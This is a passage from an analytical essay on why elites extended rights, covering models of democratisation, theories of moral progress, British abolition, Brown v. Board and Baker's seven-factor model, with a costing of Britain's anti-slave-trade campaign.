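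Whether an elite extends the vote or uses force also depends on the form of its wealth. Land is easier to tax than machines or skills, so landowners have more to fear from poor voters, which means a higher G. Disorder does less harm to land than to a factory, which needs its workers to cooperate and its customers to keep buying, so R is higher for industrialists. Landowners are also more likely to depend on forced labour, which a democratic government might end. For these reasons, industrialists should be more willing to extend the vote and landowners more willing to use force. Acemoglu and Robinson add that this may be why most revolutions, including those in Russia, Mexico and China, have happened in farming societies, where elites refused to make concessions and repression then failed.

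An elite can also reduce its losses under democracy by limiting what voters can do, for instance through a strong upper house or a constitution that protects property. Apartheid's opponents accepted some guarantees for whites to get a settlement. But the vote prevents revolt without provoking repression only if G lies between T − M and R, which is between 0.20 and 0.35 in the third row of the table. If the limits push G below that range, the poor gain too little from the vote to give up on revolt. Above it, the elite prefers to fight.

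A prosperous middle class helps for a similar reason. Its members own property, so they vote for lower taxes than the poor would, and the elite has less to fear from an election.

### Would the poor revolt, and would the elite agree?

The model treats the poor as if they were one person. But a labourer who joins an uprising may be hanged, while his neighbour who stays at home will share the benefits if it succeeds. If everyone reasons this way, nobody joins. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that rebels could deny a share to those who did not fight. They admit that people may also be willing to join only if they expect others to, but they set this difficulty aside.

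Their reply works better for land than for votes. Rebels who seize an estate can divide it among themselves, but Parliament would not give the vote only to the men who had rioted for it. If the elite gives way before a revolt, everyone in the newly enfranchised class benefits, including those who stayed at home. The excluded still need a reason to join the protests that make the threat believable. The model represents their success in organising as a fall in M, but does not explain it.

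An elite may also be divided, and some of its members may gain from a wider franchise even if nobody is about to revolt. This offers another answer to why elites extended the vote, a question Lizzeri and Persico (2004) also take up in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*. Acemoglu and Robinson sketch such a case, in which a middle-class party wants higher taxes on the rich but governs only half the time. If workers could vote, either that party or a workers' party would govern 80% of the time. The middle-class party would therefore extend the vote while in office, to make such taxes more likely after it lost power. Here too a group uses temporary power to change who will hold power later, but it does not act out of fear. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that reform came about this way in the countries they study.

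Some divisions within the elite are consistent with the theory. When a crowd threatens revolt, industrialists may want to extend the vote while landowners want to call in the troops. Both groups would be responding to the threat, and the outcome would depend on which of them controlled the government.

The model also assumes that elites judge the danger correctly, but Treisman (2020) argues in *Democracy by Mistake* that democracy has often emerged because rulers made errors rather than because they chose it. A ruler may call an election he wrongly expects to win, or hold out until he has lost control of the army. Fear of revolt could still matter in such cases, but the reform would not be the calculated bargain the model describes.

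### Do poor voters tax the rich?

The vote is worth enough to the poor for the argument to hold only if they can use it to get more of the elite's income. They may fail, because the rich can lobby, fund parties or bribe officials, and poor voters may divide by religion or race. If democracies redistribute little, G is small, and by this argument the poor should not have accepted the vote in place of revolt.

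Acemoglu and Robinson accept that political equality in a democracy is only relative. Their argument requires only that the majority does better than it would under the elite, and schools or labour laws could achieve this as well as cash. The excluded may also want things that do not appear in the tax figures, such as protection from arbitrary arrest. But if they value the vote mainly for its own sake, the elite's share of income is much less useful for predicting when they will revolt.

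The theory explains less about groups whose votes would not threaten the elite's wealth. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the enfranchisement of British women mostly to changed attitudes, partly because it moved little income from rich to poor.

### Moral beliefs as a source of leverage

Moral conviction could affect every part of this calculation without making the elite any kinder. Someone who thinks his exclusion unjust may join a march even though his own presence will hardly change the result. If he knows his neighbours feel the same way, he can expect them to come too. A shared belief may therefore explain how the excluded manage to organise, which the model does not. In that case, the elite still gives way out of fear, but the threat exists only because the excluded acted on conviction.

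Beliefs can also make repression harder or easier for a government. Soldiers may refuse to fire on people whose cause they think is just, and foreign governments may impose sanctions because their own voters are outraged. But Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that South Africa's racial ideology may have made repression easier by giving the government a justification for it.

They do not deny that people care about democracy for its own sake, but argue that their conclusions hold as long as such feelings do not override material interests. This is reasonable for the elite's half of the model, since a landowner who dislikes democracy on principle will still compare what he would lose under it with what he would lose in a revolt. It is less convincing for the excluded, who often must risk their lives for a very small personal gain.

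In *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, a paper based on his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu (2025) gives ideas a larger role. He says economists have often neglected norms and ideology, and that norms in some societies make very high inequality unacceptable. He still uses the commitment problem to explain peaceful democratisation. But if norms affect how much inequality people will tolerate, the same T could produce a revolt in one country and none in another.

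## The view that moral conviction changed what the powerful did

People who credit moral conviction think elites have sometimes helped people who could neither enrich nor hurt them, and have sometimes accepted reforms that left them worse off than refusing would have. An elite acting only from economic interest or fear would do neither. Buchanan and Powell point out that campaigners against slavery, cruel punishments and the mistreatment of animals all made moral appeals, often against opponents who had a great deal to lose.

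Anyone who holds this view has to explain why moral beliefs changed in one direction. People have believed in caste and holy war as sincerely as others believe in equal rights, so it is not enough to say that Britons came to think slavery was wrong.

### Giving reasons to other people

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, attributes moral progress to people's need to justify their conduct to others. He imagines a woman in an early human tribe who says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers. When the others ask why, she cannot just answer that this benefits her, because that gives them no reason to agree. She might say instead that she deserves more nuts because she is a great warrior. Even if this is a pretext, it commits her to giving equally good warriors the same share, and to taking less herself if her skill declines.

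The same reasoning applies beyond the tribe. Someone who admits that "it benefits me" is no justification among his neighbours will struggle to explain why "it benefits my tribe" justifies robbing strangers. The tribe may be better off if nobody raises the question. Singer thinks somebody eventually will, because reasoning is like an escalator that takes people further than they can foresee when they step on. For example, the first people to count by cutting notches in a stick had no idea that counting would lead to square roots.

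One of Singer's examples is the old European practice of confiscating a foreigner's property when he died. France's National Assembly abolished it in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited this protection to foreigners whose own countries treated French heirs equally well, and France dropped that condition in 1819. Singer thinks reason overcame first group loyalty and then the demand for reciprocity. But a country that wants foreign investors also has a selfish reason to let their heirs inherit.

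His better evidence comes from the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American race relations in the years before 1944. Myrdal observed that white Americans had to defend their racial views in discussion. People who appealed to principles about all human beings had an advantage, because every group already professed those principles.

David Hume's objection to this kind of theory is that reason can only show people how to get what they already want. If they don't care about strangers, no argument will make them care. Singer responds to the claim that people care only about their own circle by pointing to British blood donors, who were not paid and never learned who received their blood. Over a million gave each year, and when the researcher Richard Titmuss asked thousands of them why they first gave blood, fewer than 2% gave a self-interested reason. So some people do act altruistically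 towards strangers, although giving a pint of blood is a small sacrifice.

### Reading and sympathy

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives sympathy a larger role. He thinks that cheaper books and wider literacy did much to turn eighteenth-century Europeans against judicial torture, gruesome executions and slavery within a few generations. Novels let readers spend hours in the mind of someone unlike themselves, such as a servant girl, which may make such people harder to ignore afterwards. Printing also let writers attack one another's arguments across borders, so a bad defence of an old practice was less likely to go unanswered. Cesare Beccaria's 1764 essay against torture and harsh punishment found readers all over Europe.

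Printing and literacy spread before these reforms, which fits Pinker's view. But trade and the power of the state were growing too, and Pinker credits those with much of the fall in homicide. Sympathy also doesn't always favour outsiders. In the World Economic Forum's *What drives moral progress?*, the philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein observes that natural selection explains xenophobia as well as empathy. She concludes that people need argument to decide which to encourage.

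Writers who wanted readers to sympathize with outsiders also had to make those outsiders seem harmless. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to "awaken sympathy and feeling for the African race". Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, notes that she portrayed enslaved people as helpless and unthreatening.

### Safety and the moral circle

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a society values for their own sake. Buchanan and Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, argue that its size depends on how dangerous outsiders seem. To early humans, strangers could bring disease, compete for food or attack, but they could also be partners for trade and marriage. People who could be either hostile or welcoming, depending on the situation, did better than people who were always hostile. We have therefore inherited the capacity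 for both attitudes, and signs of threat while we are growing up push us towards hostility.

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of early human life. If those conditions return, or enough people come to believe they have, the moral circle can shrink.

On this account, moral conviction depends on material conditions but is not a form of self-interest. For example, a family may give to charity only in years when it can afford to, but it still gives to help other people and ends up with less money.

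Buchanan and Powell also disagree with Acemoglu and Robinson about how fear affects an elite. For Acemoglu and Robinson, a frightened elite concedes more, while Buchanan and Powell's view implies that it would care less about the people who frighten it. Both could be true of the same landowner, who might vote for reform in a panic while despising the rioters more than ever. He would then be likely to give as little as he could and to take it back when he felt safe. Someone who acted from conviction would have no reason to do either.

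Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, objects to a similar hypothesis, that comfort and security make people liberal, because aristocrats were the most comfortable people of the past and they oppressed everybody else. Buchanan and Powell have a partial answer, since their theory concerns threats from outsiders and aristocrats still had to worry about plague, invasion and rebellion. Cofnas's objection about women is harder for them to answer. Men oppressed women without seeing them as a dangerous, disease-carrying enemy, so feeling safer does not explain why men stopped.

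### How weak convictions can carry a vote

Most people will not give up much for strangers, but a reform may not require them to. Suppose that 950 voters would each pay up to £5 to end a cruel trade, and that ending it would cost each of them £1 in higher prices. Another 50 voters are traders who would lose £60 each. The 950 will vote to end the trade. They would do so even if they had to compensate the traders in full, because that would add about £3.16 to each voter's cost, for a total of £4.16. If each trader stood to lose £100, full compensation would raise the total to £6.26, which is more than the 950 would pay, though they might still end the trade without compensation.

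In practice the traders start with an advantage, because a man with £60 at stake will pay for lobbyists, while a man who would give up £5 for his conscience will not spend his evenings collecting signatures. So the reform also needs a minority who care far more than the rest and will organise, bring the issue to a vote and make it awkward for others to stay neutral.

Huemer thinks such minorities argue better than their opponents, because people who can see past their society's conventions tend to be unusually thoughtful. He thinks they are also more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders, whom others listen to. He offers this as a plausible generalisation, without data, and there are exceptions, such as Aristotle, who was thoughtful and influential but defended slavery.

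None of this helps if the 50 traders are the government. The reformers must then outvote them, frighten them or persuade enough of them, and persuasion is much harder when each trader has £60 to lose. Moral conviction can easily change a decision only when the people making it aren't the ones who would lose money.

### What the moral view predicts

Only the moral view leads us to expect that decision-makers will sometimes knowingly accept a net loss. The example of the traders suggests that moral conviction will succeed most often when the loss falls on a few people or is spread so thinly that hardly anyone notices, and will fail more often when the majority would have to give up something substantial. Foreign aid fits this pattern. Cofnas reports that the United States spent less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and that in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought even this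 was too much, while only 6% wanted to spend more.

The moral view's other distinctive prediction is that societies will sometimes come to care about people and animals without leverage. The philosopher Peter Railton expected societies to take more account, over the long run, of groups that can mobilise to some degree. Buchanan and Powell reply that societies have often come to care about groups that cannot, including animals. In *Butchering Benevolence*, Sauer (2019) adds that standard evolutionary explanations seem unable to account for moral concern that extends beyond useful partners in cooperation.

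### Does agreement show that liberal values are true?

Huemer makes the more ambitious claim that moral progress is evidence of moral truth. He points to the spread of liberalism, which he defines as the belief that people are moral equals, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to needless violence and coercion. Over the past few centuries, countries around the world have moved towards these values on slavery, torture, war, votes for women and much else.

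Huemer thinks that anyone who explains each moral change by a separate cause must believe in an enormous coincidence. Lincoln freed slaves to help the Union win a war, and industry may have made slavery inefficient. But the American war does not explain why slavery became illegal in every country, and industry does not obviously explain why people also turned against torture. Huemer thinks instead that human beings can recognise moral truths, though badly at first, and correct their errors over centuries, as they have in astronomy or medicine. When he says that slavery ended because it was unjust, he means that people were likely to discover the injustice in time, and that they tend to abolish what they think seriously unjust.

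Cofnas offers a debunking explanation, one that accounts for a belief without assuming it is true. He argues that most people have always disliked being bullied. No nomadic foraging group that anthropologists have studied lets one man give another orders, and all of them have rules for sharing meat. Farming produced large populations that needed hierarchies, and rulers with armies were much harder to resist. When ordinary people regained some political power, they again demanded better treatment for themselves.

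Self-interest of this kind explains why a majority claims rights for itself. To explain why others gained rights too, Cofnas adds three further causes:

- People tend to feel for those they live among, unless fear or hatred prevents it.
- One group's success encourages the next. In Massachusetts an enslaved woman, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state constitution in 1780, with its claim that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won.
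- Better policing makes violence rarer, and people who seldom see violence become more sensitive to it.

Cofnas asks why the American revolutionaries, if they had discovered a moral truth about equality, did not apply it to their slaves. Huemer's answer is that even reformers rarely get more than a step ahead of their own society. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but would not tolerate atheists. The revolutionaries' failure to extend equality to their slaves therefore fits either theory.

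Cofnas weakens the argument from coincidence. If majorities gained power in many countries, that alone could have improved the law on several subjects at once. But he is questioning whether moral beliefs are true, and false beliefs can also change what people do. Someone who opposes slavery out of empathy, even though ending it would cost them money, is acting from moral conviction whether or not empathy is a guide to moral facts. Conviction could therefore still have been a substantial cause under Cofnas's own explanation.

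Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), denies that there is any convergence to explain. He thinks cultures have always agreed on basic values, and that the improvement is mainly in their institutions. Progress happens through cultural evolution, in which each generation inherits norms and institutions, changes some and passes them on. Social movements win new rights, people try new ways of living together, and research discredits old beliefs that some groups are inferior. Institutions preserve the results, so later generations do not have to work them out again.

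Sauer also thinks this process favours improvement, and borrows Ralph Waldo Emerson's remark that things refuse to be mismanaged for long. But slavery lasted for thousands of years. Buchanan and Powell are more cautious. According to a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they see no uniform tendency towards progress, even in the size of the moral circle.

### Why old arguments took so long to work

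*Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that if moral arguments cause reform, they should have caused it sooner. It cites moral insights that changed little. The Indian emperor Ashoka issued an edict against slaughtering animals in the third century BCE, yet people still eat meat. Jeremy Bentham wrote essays against punishing sodomy but never published them, and he left women out of his public case for extending the vote because he expected ridicule.

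Huemer's point about small steps helps explain why Bentham failed to persuade his readers, since his views were too far from theirs. Pinker can say that an argument has little effect while few people can read it. Singer admits that it is a matter of chance when a questioner like Socrates appears and whether anyone listens, and he claims only that reasoning has a direction in the long run. That protects his theory from the objection, but the theory then explains little about why a reform came in one decade rather than another.

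In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah examines the end of duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and Atlantic slavery. The case against each practice was familiar long before people gave it up, and he argues that reformers succeeded only when the practice had come to seem dishonourable. Chinese critics had long complained that footbinding crippled girls, but it collapsed within a few decades around 1900, after educated Chinese began to feel that it made their country look ridiculous to foreigners. Parents had bound their daughters' feet partly to make them marriageable, so reformers formed societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

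A wish for honour is partly selfish, since people enjoy respect. But a practice brings shame only if other people disapprove of it, and they often disapprove because they think it wrong. Their moral convictions can therefore lead someone to give up a practice he has no moral objection to. Appiah's cases are thus poor evidence that the people who gave up a practice had come to think it wrong, but better evidence that somebody's moral opinion mattered.

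In all these replies, an argument still needs favourable conditions. A commenter on the forum post notes that economic conditions might limit which moral views people can act on but leave them a real choice within those limits, or they might determine everything, so that moral views merely follow. A country that had the conditions but no strong campaign would help to decide between the two. The Netherlands was among the richest and most literate countries in eighteenth-century Europe, but Brown attributes the end of its slave trade to British pressure, so wealth and literacy were evidently not enough there.

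## The view that interests and values worked together

If moral arguments succeed only under favourable conditions, material interests may be among those conditions. A mill owner can sincerely believe that slavery is wrong and find this easier to believe because he owns no slaves. Several historians, lawyers and philosophers therefore attribute moral progress to both interest and conviction, though they disagree about how the two combine.

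### Did antislavery suit employers?

The historian David Brion Davis found it ironic that antislavery first won mass support in Britain, whose factories and mines exploited men, women and children. In *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975) he rejected Williams's explanation because slavery still made money. He looked at the Quaker bankers, merchants and manufacturers who backed the campaign and who also worried about discipline among their own workers. Davis argued that antislavery campaigners made the rest of the economic order look acceptable by treating slavery as a uniquely wicked exception. A mill hand who had to take the wage on offer or go hungry still counted as free because nobody owned him.

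Davis did not think employers had planned this, though Eric Foner notes in *Slavery in the Modern World*, published in The Nation, that some readers mistook his argument for a conspiracy theory. Davis traced antislavery belief itself to religion and the Enlightenment, and used class interest to explain why a country run by men of property let the abolitionists win.

Thomas Haskell, another historian, attacked this argument in two essays in 1985. According to *Adam Rothman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* (Pinkard, 2014), Haskell complained that Davis had to assume people deceived themselves. Haskell thought class interest wasn't needed to explain why Quakers cared more about slaves than about mill hands, since everyone's concern for others is selective.

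Flynn (2017), in *Philosophers, Historians, and Suffering Strangers*, sets out Haskell's main example. You could sell your car, fly to a country with a famine and save at least one person from starving. You stay at home, the person dies, and hardly anyone blames you. Haskell thought that four conditions must hold before people will come to a stranger's aid:

1. They accept a moral rule that requires helping strangers.
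2. They see their own failure to act as one cause of the suffering.
3. They know of something they could do that would end it.
4. Doing it is so ordinary, easy and reliable that not doing it would seem like a deliberate choice.

Christians had accepted such a rule for centuries. Haskell argued that markets supplied much of what was missing. A merchant who signs a contract for next year's cargo has to keep his promises and think about what his actions will do far away, so he gets used to the idea that he can affect distant events. *Trust, Trade, and Moral Progress* (Anomaly, 2017) similarly argues that trade makes people more trustworthy. Quakers also developed ways for ordinary people to act against slavery, such as mass petitions and boycotts.

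Davis replied that Haskell's example of the stranger is useless for understanding slavery, because the stranger's suffering is not caused by anyone's oppression. Britons who bought sugar were already paying for the system that abolitionists wanted them to end. Flynn thinks Haskell's theory can account for this, because people may feel responsible either when they could relieve suffering or when they are helping to cause it. Haskell's own model abolitionist, the Quaker John Woolman, told slaveholders in a 1746 essay that they shared the guilt for injuries to people thousands of miles away. That argument is easier to follow for someone who understands supply and demand, so markets may still have helped abolitionism.

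John Ashworth, who joined the exchange in 1987, asked why the American South produced no such humanitarianism despite its busy markets in cotton and human beings. Sinha, in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism*, asks the same question about the Dutch, whose early capitalism matched Britain's. Markets alone were evidently not enough to produce humanitarianism. UCLA's *How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers* describes experiments on a narrower hypothesis, that people come to care about distant others if they notice how their own decisions affected those people and empathise with them. Slave traders had good reason to avoid noticing what they did to the people they sold, or empathising with them.

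Ashworth agreed with Davis that wage labour mattered more than trade. He argued that as wage labour spread in the northern United States, people developed a new regard for family life and individual conscience, both of which slavery violated.

Sinha objects that all three men paid too little attention to the abolitionists. Elizabeth Heyrick, the first person in Britain or America to call for immediate abolition, also championed workers' rights and defended slave rebellions. Parliament modelled its hearings on child and factory labour on its earlier hearings on the slave trade. Antislavery may have led some people to see wage labour as freedom, but others learned from it how to campaign against the factories. Davis accepted that the movement had radical effects as well.

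Figueroa and Fouka's records allow a rough check of Haskell's and Davis's theories. Haskell's theory suggests that merchants should have led the movement, because they traded over the longest distances. Manufacturers did more than merchants, which fits Davis's theory better, though their lack of plantation ties could explain this on its own. The records don't show that manufacturers opposed slavery because doing so made wage labour look free.

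### Bell and Dudziak on desegregation

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court declared segregated public schools unconstitutional. Black parents had been challenging such schools in court for about a century. Derrick Bell, a law professor who had litigated desegregation cases, asked why the Court agreed with them in 1954. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980), he answered that the courts accommodate Black people's interest in equality "only when it converges with the interests of whites".

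Bell named three such interests. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in Asia and Africa. Black veterans who had fought for freedom abroad might turn against a country that denied it to them at home. Some white people thought segregation was holding back industry in the South.

He did not deny that some whites opposed segregation on moral grounds, but he thought they were too few to bring about reform on their own. His thesis also implies that reform will stop where it begins to threaten the position of better-off whites. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), for example, the Court refused to make Detroit's mostly white suburbs join the city's desegregation plan.

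The legal historian Mary Dudziak presented evidence for the Cold War motive from government archives in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988) and *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000). American embassies had been reporting to Washington on how foreign newspapers covered lynching and segregation, and how Soviet propaganda used them. In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief in *Brown* supporting the challenge to segregation. The brief quoted the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, who said that racial discrimination constantly embarrassed the government in its dealings with other countries. Within an hour of the ruling, the government's foreign radio service was broadcasting the news to Eastern Europe.

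Officials wrote many of these documents before the ruling, which makes them better evidence of motive than anything said afterwards. But they show what diplomats and government lawyers wanted, not why the nine judges ruled as they did, and the Court's opinion does not mention foreign policy. The Cold War also hurt the campaign against segregation, since segregationists could call their opponents communists. Segregation embarrassed the government largely because people abroad thought it wrong, so the government's self-interest depended on other people's moral convictions.

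A government that worries about its image can be satisfied with the appearance of change. Ten years after *Brown*, only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

Justin Driver (2011), in *Rethinking the Interest-Convergence Thesis*, objects that Bell writes as if all white people had one interest and all Black people another. A diplomat in Washington and a white farmer in Mississippi, for example, had very different interests in segregation. Driver also thinks Bell gives Black campaigners and white judges too little credit for their own choices, and that the thesis cannot be refuted. Almost any reform benefits some white people, so a historian who looks for them afterwards will find them. To make the thesis testable, historians have to show that the decision-makers had those benefits in mind at the time. Dudziak shows this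 for the Justice Department but not for the judges.

### How pressure can change convictions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that pressure can change powerful people's beliefs as well as their incentives. She thinks power biases moral reasoning. People who give orders seldom have to listen to objections, and they easily mistake what suits them for what is right. Singer's nut-gatherer had to justify herself because her neighbours could refuse her, but a slaveholder could punish any slave who asked him for a reason.

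The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises a lecture in which Anderson discusses John Newton, a slave trader. Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about his work. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

Thinking harder might not have helped Newton, since he would have started from the same assumptions. Anderson thinks people like him need someone to challenge them, whether by argument, petition, strike or revolt. Any of these can force the powerful to defend something they had taken for granted. For example, a planter can't credibly assure Parliament that his slaves are content after they have burned down his estate.

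Freed people kept challenging their former masters after emancipation. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as "experiments in living", in which people test a moral principle by trying to live by it. Planters generally thought free labour meant working on the old estates for wages, while many freed people wanted land of their own. Freed people helped change what others understood freedom to mean by fighting over the terms of work. Anderson thinks such experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can take part.

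In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) also proposes a way to recognise moral progress by looking at how a change came about, without assuming that present-day values are right. If people learned something or lost a bias along the way, we have some reason to think the new norm is better. By this standard, pressure that merely frightened people into obedience would not count in a norm's favour.

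However, Anderson generalises from few cases, and nearly all of them concern slavery. Even with slavery, resistance did not always improve people's reasoning. Sinha notes that the Haitian Revolution made slaveholders elsewhere in the Americas more zealous, as Buchanan and Powell's theory about threats would predict. The people who changed their minds seem to have been mostly those with little left to lose, and Newton had given up the slave trade decades before he condemned it. Laws that protect animals would also be hard to explain if only resistance by the oppressed could correct moral bias. It is safer to conclude that resistance is one of several ways powerful people come to notice a wrong.

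### Baker's seven factors

In 2020 Mauricio Baker combined most of these causes in a single model. He developed it during a summer research programme, mainly by comparing how different countries ended slavery and extended the vote. He warned readers that he was not a professional historian.

In the model, group A holds power and decides whether to include group B, either by protecting it in law or by giving it political representation. Baker chose these forms of inclusion because they are hard to take away later. Extending Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, he assumes that both groups care mostly, but not only, about their own material welfare. Group A includes group B when it expects the advantages to outweigh the disadvantages. Group B may also overthrow the government and include itself, as the slaves of Saint-Domingue did.

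Three factors make exclusion more likely to arise and last, and four do the same for inclusion:

| Factor | Favours | What it means | One of Baker's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable exploitation | Exclusion | A can profit from B's labour or property | Slavery ended early in New England, where it earned little |
| Costs of inclusion | Exclusion | B would use its new power in ways that cost A money, such as higher taxes | The most unequal states in the Americas were the slowest to democratise |
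| Exclusive values | Exclusion | A wants to keep B out even without material gain | The United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War |
| Resistance | Inclusion | B can revolt or cause costly disruption | Jamaican slaves rose shortly before British emancipation |
| Alliances | Inclusion | A expects B to use its new power to A's benefit | American frontier states extended the vote early to attract settlers |
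| Pressure from other societies | Inclusion | Foreigners reward inclusion, punish exclusion or help B resist | Britain pressed other countries to end their slave trades |
| Inclusive values | Inclusion | A wants to include B for B's own sake | Abolitionist societies campaigned in Britain, New England and Puerto Rico |

Baker compares the factors to weights on a scale, but some of them affect one another. Foreign pressure can come from moral conviction or a wish to harm competitors. British planters, for example, supported diplomacy to stop rival planters from importing slaves. Inclusive values also depend partly on civil liberties, since abolitionists could not organise freely in the American South or under France's authoritarian governments.

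Baker concludes that Singer, Pinker and Buchanan overstate the role benevolence played. He therefore expects less progress for groups without influence and thinks mass automation would tend to erode democracy.

### Did values change afterwards?

If conviction was only one cause among several, Baker has to explain why so many people now believe in equality. He conjectures that values mostly changed after inclusion, and suggests how:

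- Newly included people use their power to spread beliefs that protect them from being shut out again.
- People absorb the rules of the society they live in, including the new one.
- Organisations build other arguments on the new rule, as when a trade union compares bad working conditions to slavery, and then find it hard to oppose.
- Businesses that depended on exclusion close, so fewer people have a reason to defend it.

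Baker calls this conjecture speculative and says he did not examine it in detail. Comparing dates can test it. In Britain, mass petitioning against the slave trade began nearly two decades before abolition, so some values had changed first.

American opinion on school segregation fits the conjecture in some places and not in others. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported surveys in which about 30% of white Americans favoured integrated schools in 1942 and about half did in 1956, when the South had barely begun to integrate. Among white Southerners, about 2% favoured them in 1942 and only about 30% in 1963. Most white Southerners came to favour integration only after the federal government had begun to enforce it. Opinion seems to have shifted before integration in places where it would disturb few people's lives, but only afterwards where segregation was most entrenched.

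### Could a model with seven factors fail a test?

Baker admits that his factors overlap. If industrial work makes it easier for slaves to wreck equipment, that could count as stronger resistance or as less profitable exploitation, but it should not count twice. He also says that the model is qualitative and may leave out other factors, and that some evidence casts doubt on his assumption that economic motives usually outweigh ideological ones.

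He drew many of the factors from the same cases he cites as evidence for them, and he did not study abolition in Brazil or China. When a reader asked how well the model would fit other historical cases, he said he was unsure what economic incentives there had been for decolonisation. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that five more case studies would change his mind about any given core conclusion.

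The lack of weights is a more serious problem. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 128 combinations. In 15 of them only factors that favour inclusion are present, in 7 only factors that favour exclusion are present, and in one there are no factors. The other 105 have at least one factor on each side, and without weights the model is compatible with either outcome. Someone who already knows the result can always say that the winning side weighed more. Britain in 1833 was one of these mixed cases, with profitable plantations on one side and petitions and a revolt on the other.

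Some of the model's claims could prove false. If one factor changes while the others stay the same, the chance of inclusion should move in the direction Baker predicts. For example, if two colonies had equally profitable plantations and equally strong antislavery movements, but only one had had a major revolt, emancipation should usually have come sooner in that colony. If that pattern did not hold, resistance would not belong on the list of factors. Leon-Ablan's finding about revolts and votes in Parliament comes close to such a test and fits Baker's prediction.

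To test the whole model, someone would have to estimate the weights from one set of reforms, score the factors in another set without knowing how those cases turned out, and compare the predictions with what happened. Baker did not attempt this, so historians can use his model to decide which causes to look for, but not to determine which mattered most.

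## Whether Britain ended slavery at its own expense

British abolition is the hardest case for the view that self-interest drives moral progress. Britain gave up a slave trade it dominated, paid to free the slaves in its colonies, and spent decades trying to stop other countries from shipping slaves. Self-interest may still explain these steps if they cost little, or if Britons did not know what they would cost. It cannot explain them on its own if Britons knowingly accepted a large loss.

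### What the sugar colonies were worth in 1807

Williams thought the sugar islands had been declining since 1776. The American historian Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), named for his claim that Britain destroyed a healthy part of its own economy. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, draws on figures from Drescher and other historians. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–6. Both shares were rising. The British West Indies made up 21% of Britain's overseas trade in 1803–7, their highest share ever.

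Williams's argument depends, as Figueroa and Fouka point out, on how much the colonies mattered relative to the rest of the economy. A defender of Williams can therefore reply that British industry was growing fast, but in overseas trade even the relative importance of the West Indies peaked in the years of abolition. A better reply is that a record crop need not bring a record profit. The glut that Williams described would appear in these figures as high output, so planters' profits and estate prices would be better evidence than tonnage.

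The economic decline of Britain's West Indian colonies is easier to see by 1833. In the 35 years after Britain left the slave trade, their sugar output fell by nearly 25%, while output in rival slave economies more than tripled. But leaving the trade caused much of this, because Cuban and Brazilian planters could still buy slaves and British planters could not. By the time Parliament voted for emancipation, its own earlier vote had already made the colonies less valuable.

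### The cost of suppressing the slave trade

Kaufmann and Pape call a policy a costly moral action if a state justifies it on moral grounds and it leaves the state's own citizens worse off on balance. They also require that many citizens know it has a cost and its strongest supporters bear some of it. They estimated what the campaign against the slave trade cost people in Britain from 1808 to 1867.

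| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average (%) |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic effort | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade itself, with supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |
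| Total as stated | 1.78 |

The eight lines actually add up to 1.95. The difference equals the line for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with supplies to slave traders. Either total is large compared with foreign aid. From 1975 to 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their income in untied aid (aid the recipient need not spend on the donor's goods), and Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81%. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease in the navy's West Africa Squadron. The campaign damaged relations with France and the United States, and led to a short undeclared war with Brazil in 1850.

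Only about a ninth of the estimated cost passed through the Treasury. Three quarters is business that British merchants and shipowners would have done if the slave trade had continued, which nobody can observe directly. A merchant who stopped trading with Jamaica could send his ship elsewhere, so lost sales overstate the loss to the country unless he had no other use for it. Part of what consumers overpaid for sugar also went to planters, most of whom lived in England, so not all of it was lost to the country. However, if we cut the lost business to a quarter of its estimated value and keep everything else, the campaign still cost about 0.8% of national income a year, roughly what Norway gave in untied aid. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, which cites the study, discusses how people have mythologised the campaign and concludes that liberal states should use force sparingly. That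 is a criticism of Britain's methods more than of the claim that it lost money.

Britain got little in return. Some supporters had promised more trade with Africa in other goods, but this did not happen, and the naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the important sea routes. West Indian planters wanted Britain to cut off their rivals' supply of slaves, but by the late 1830s they had almost no political influence.

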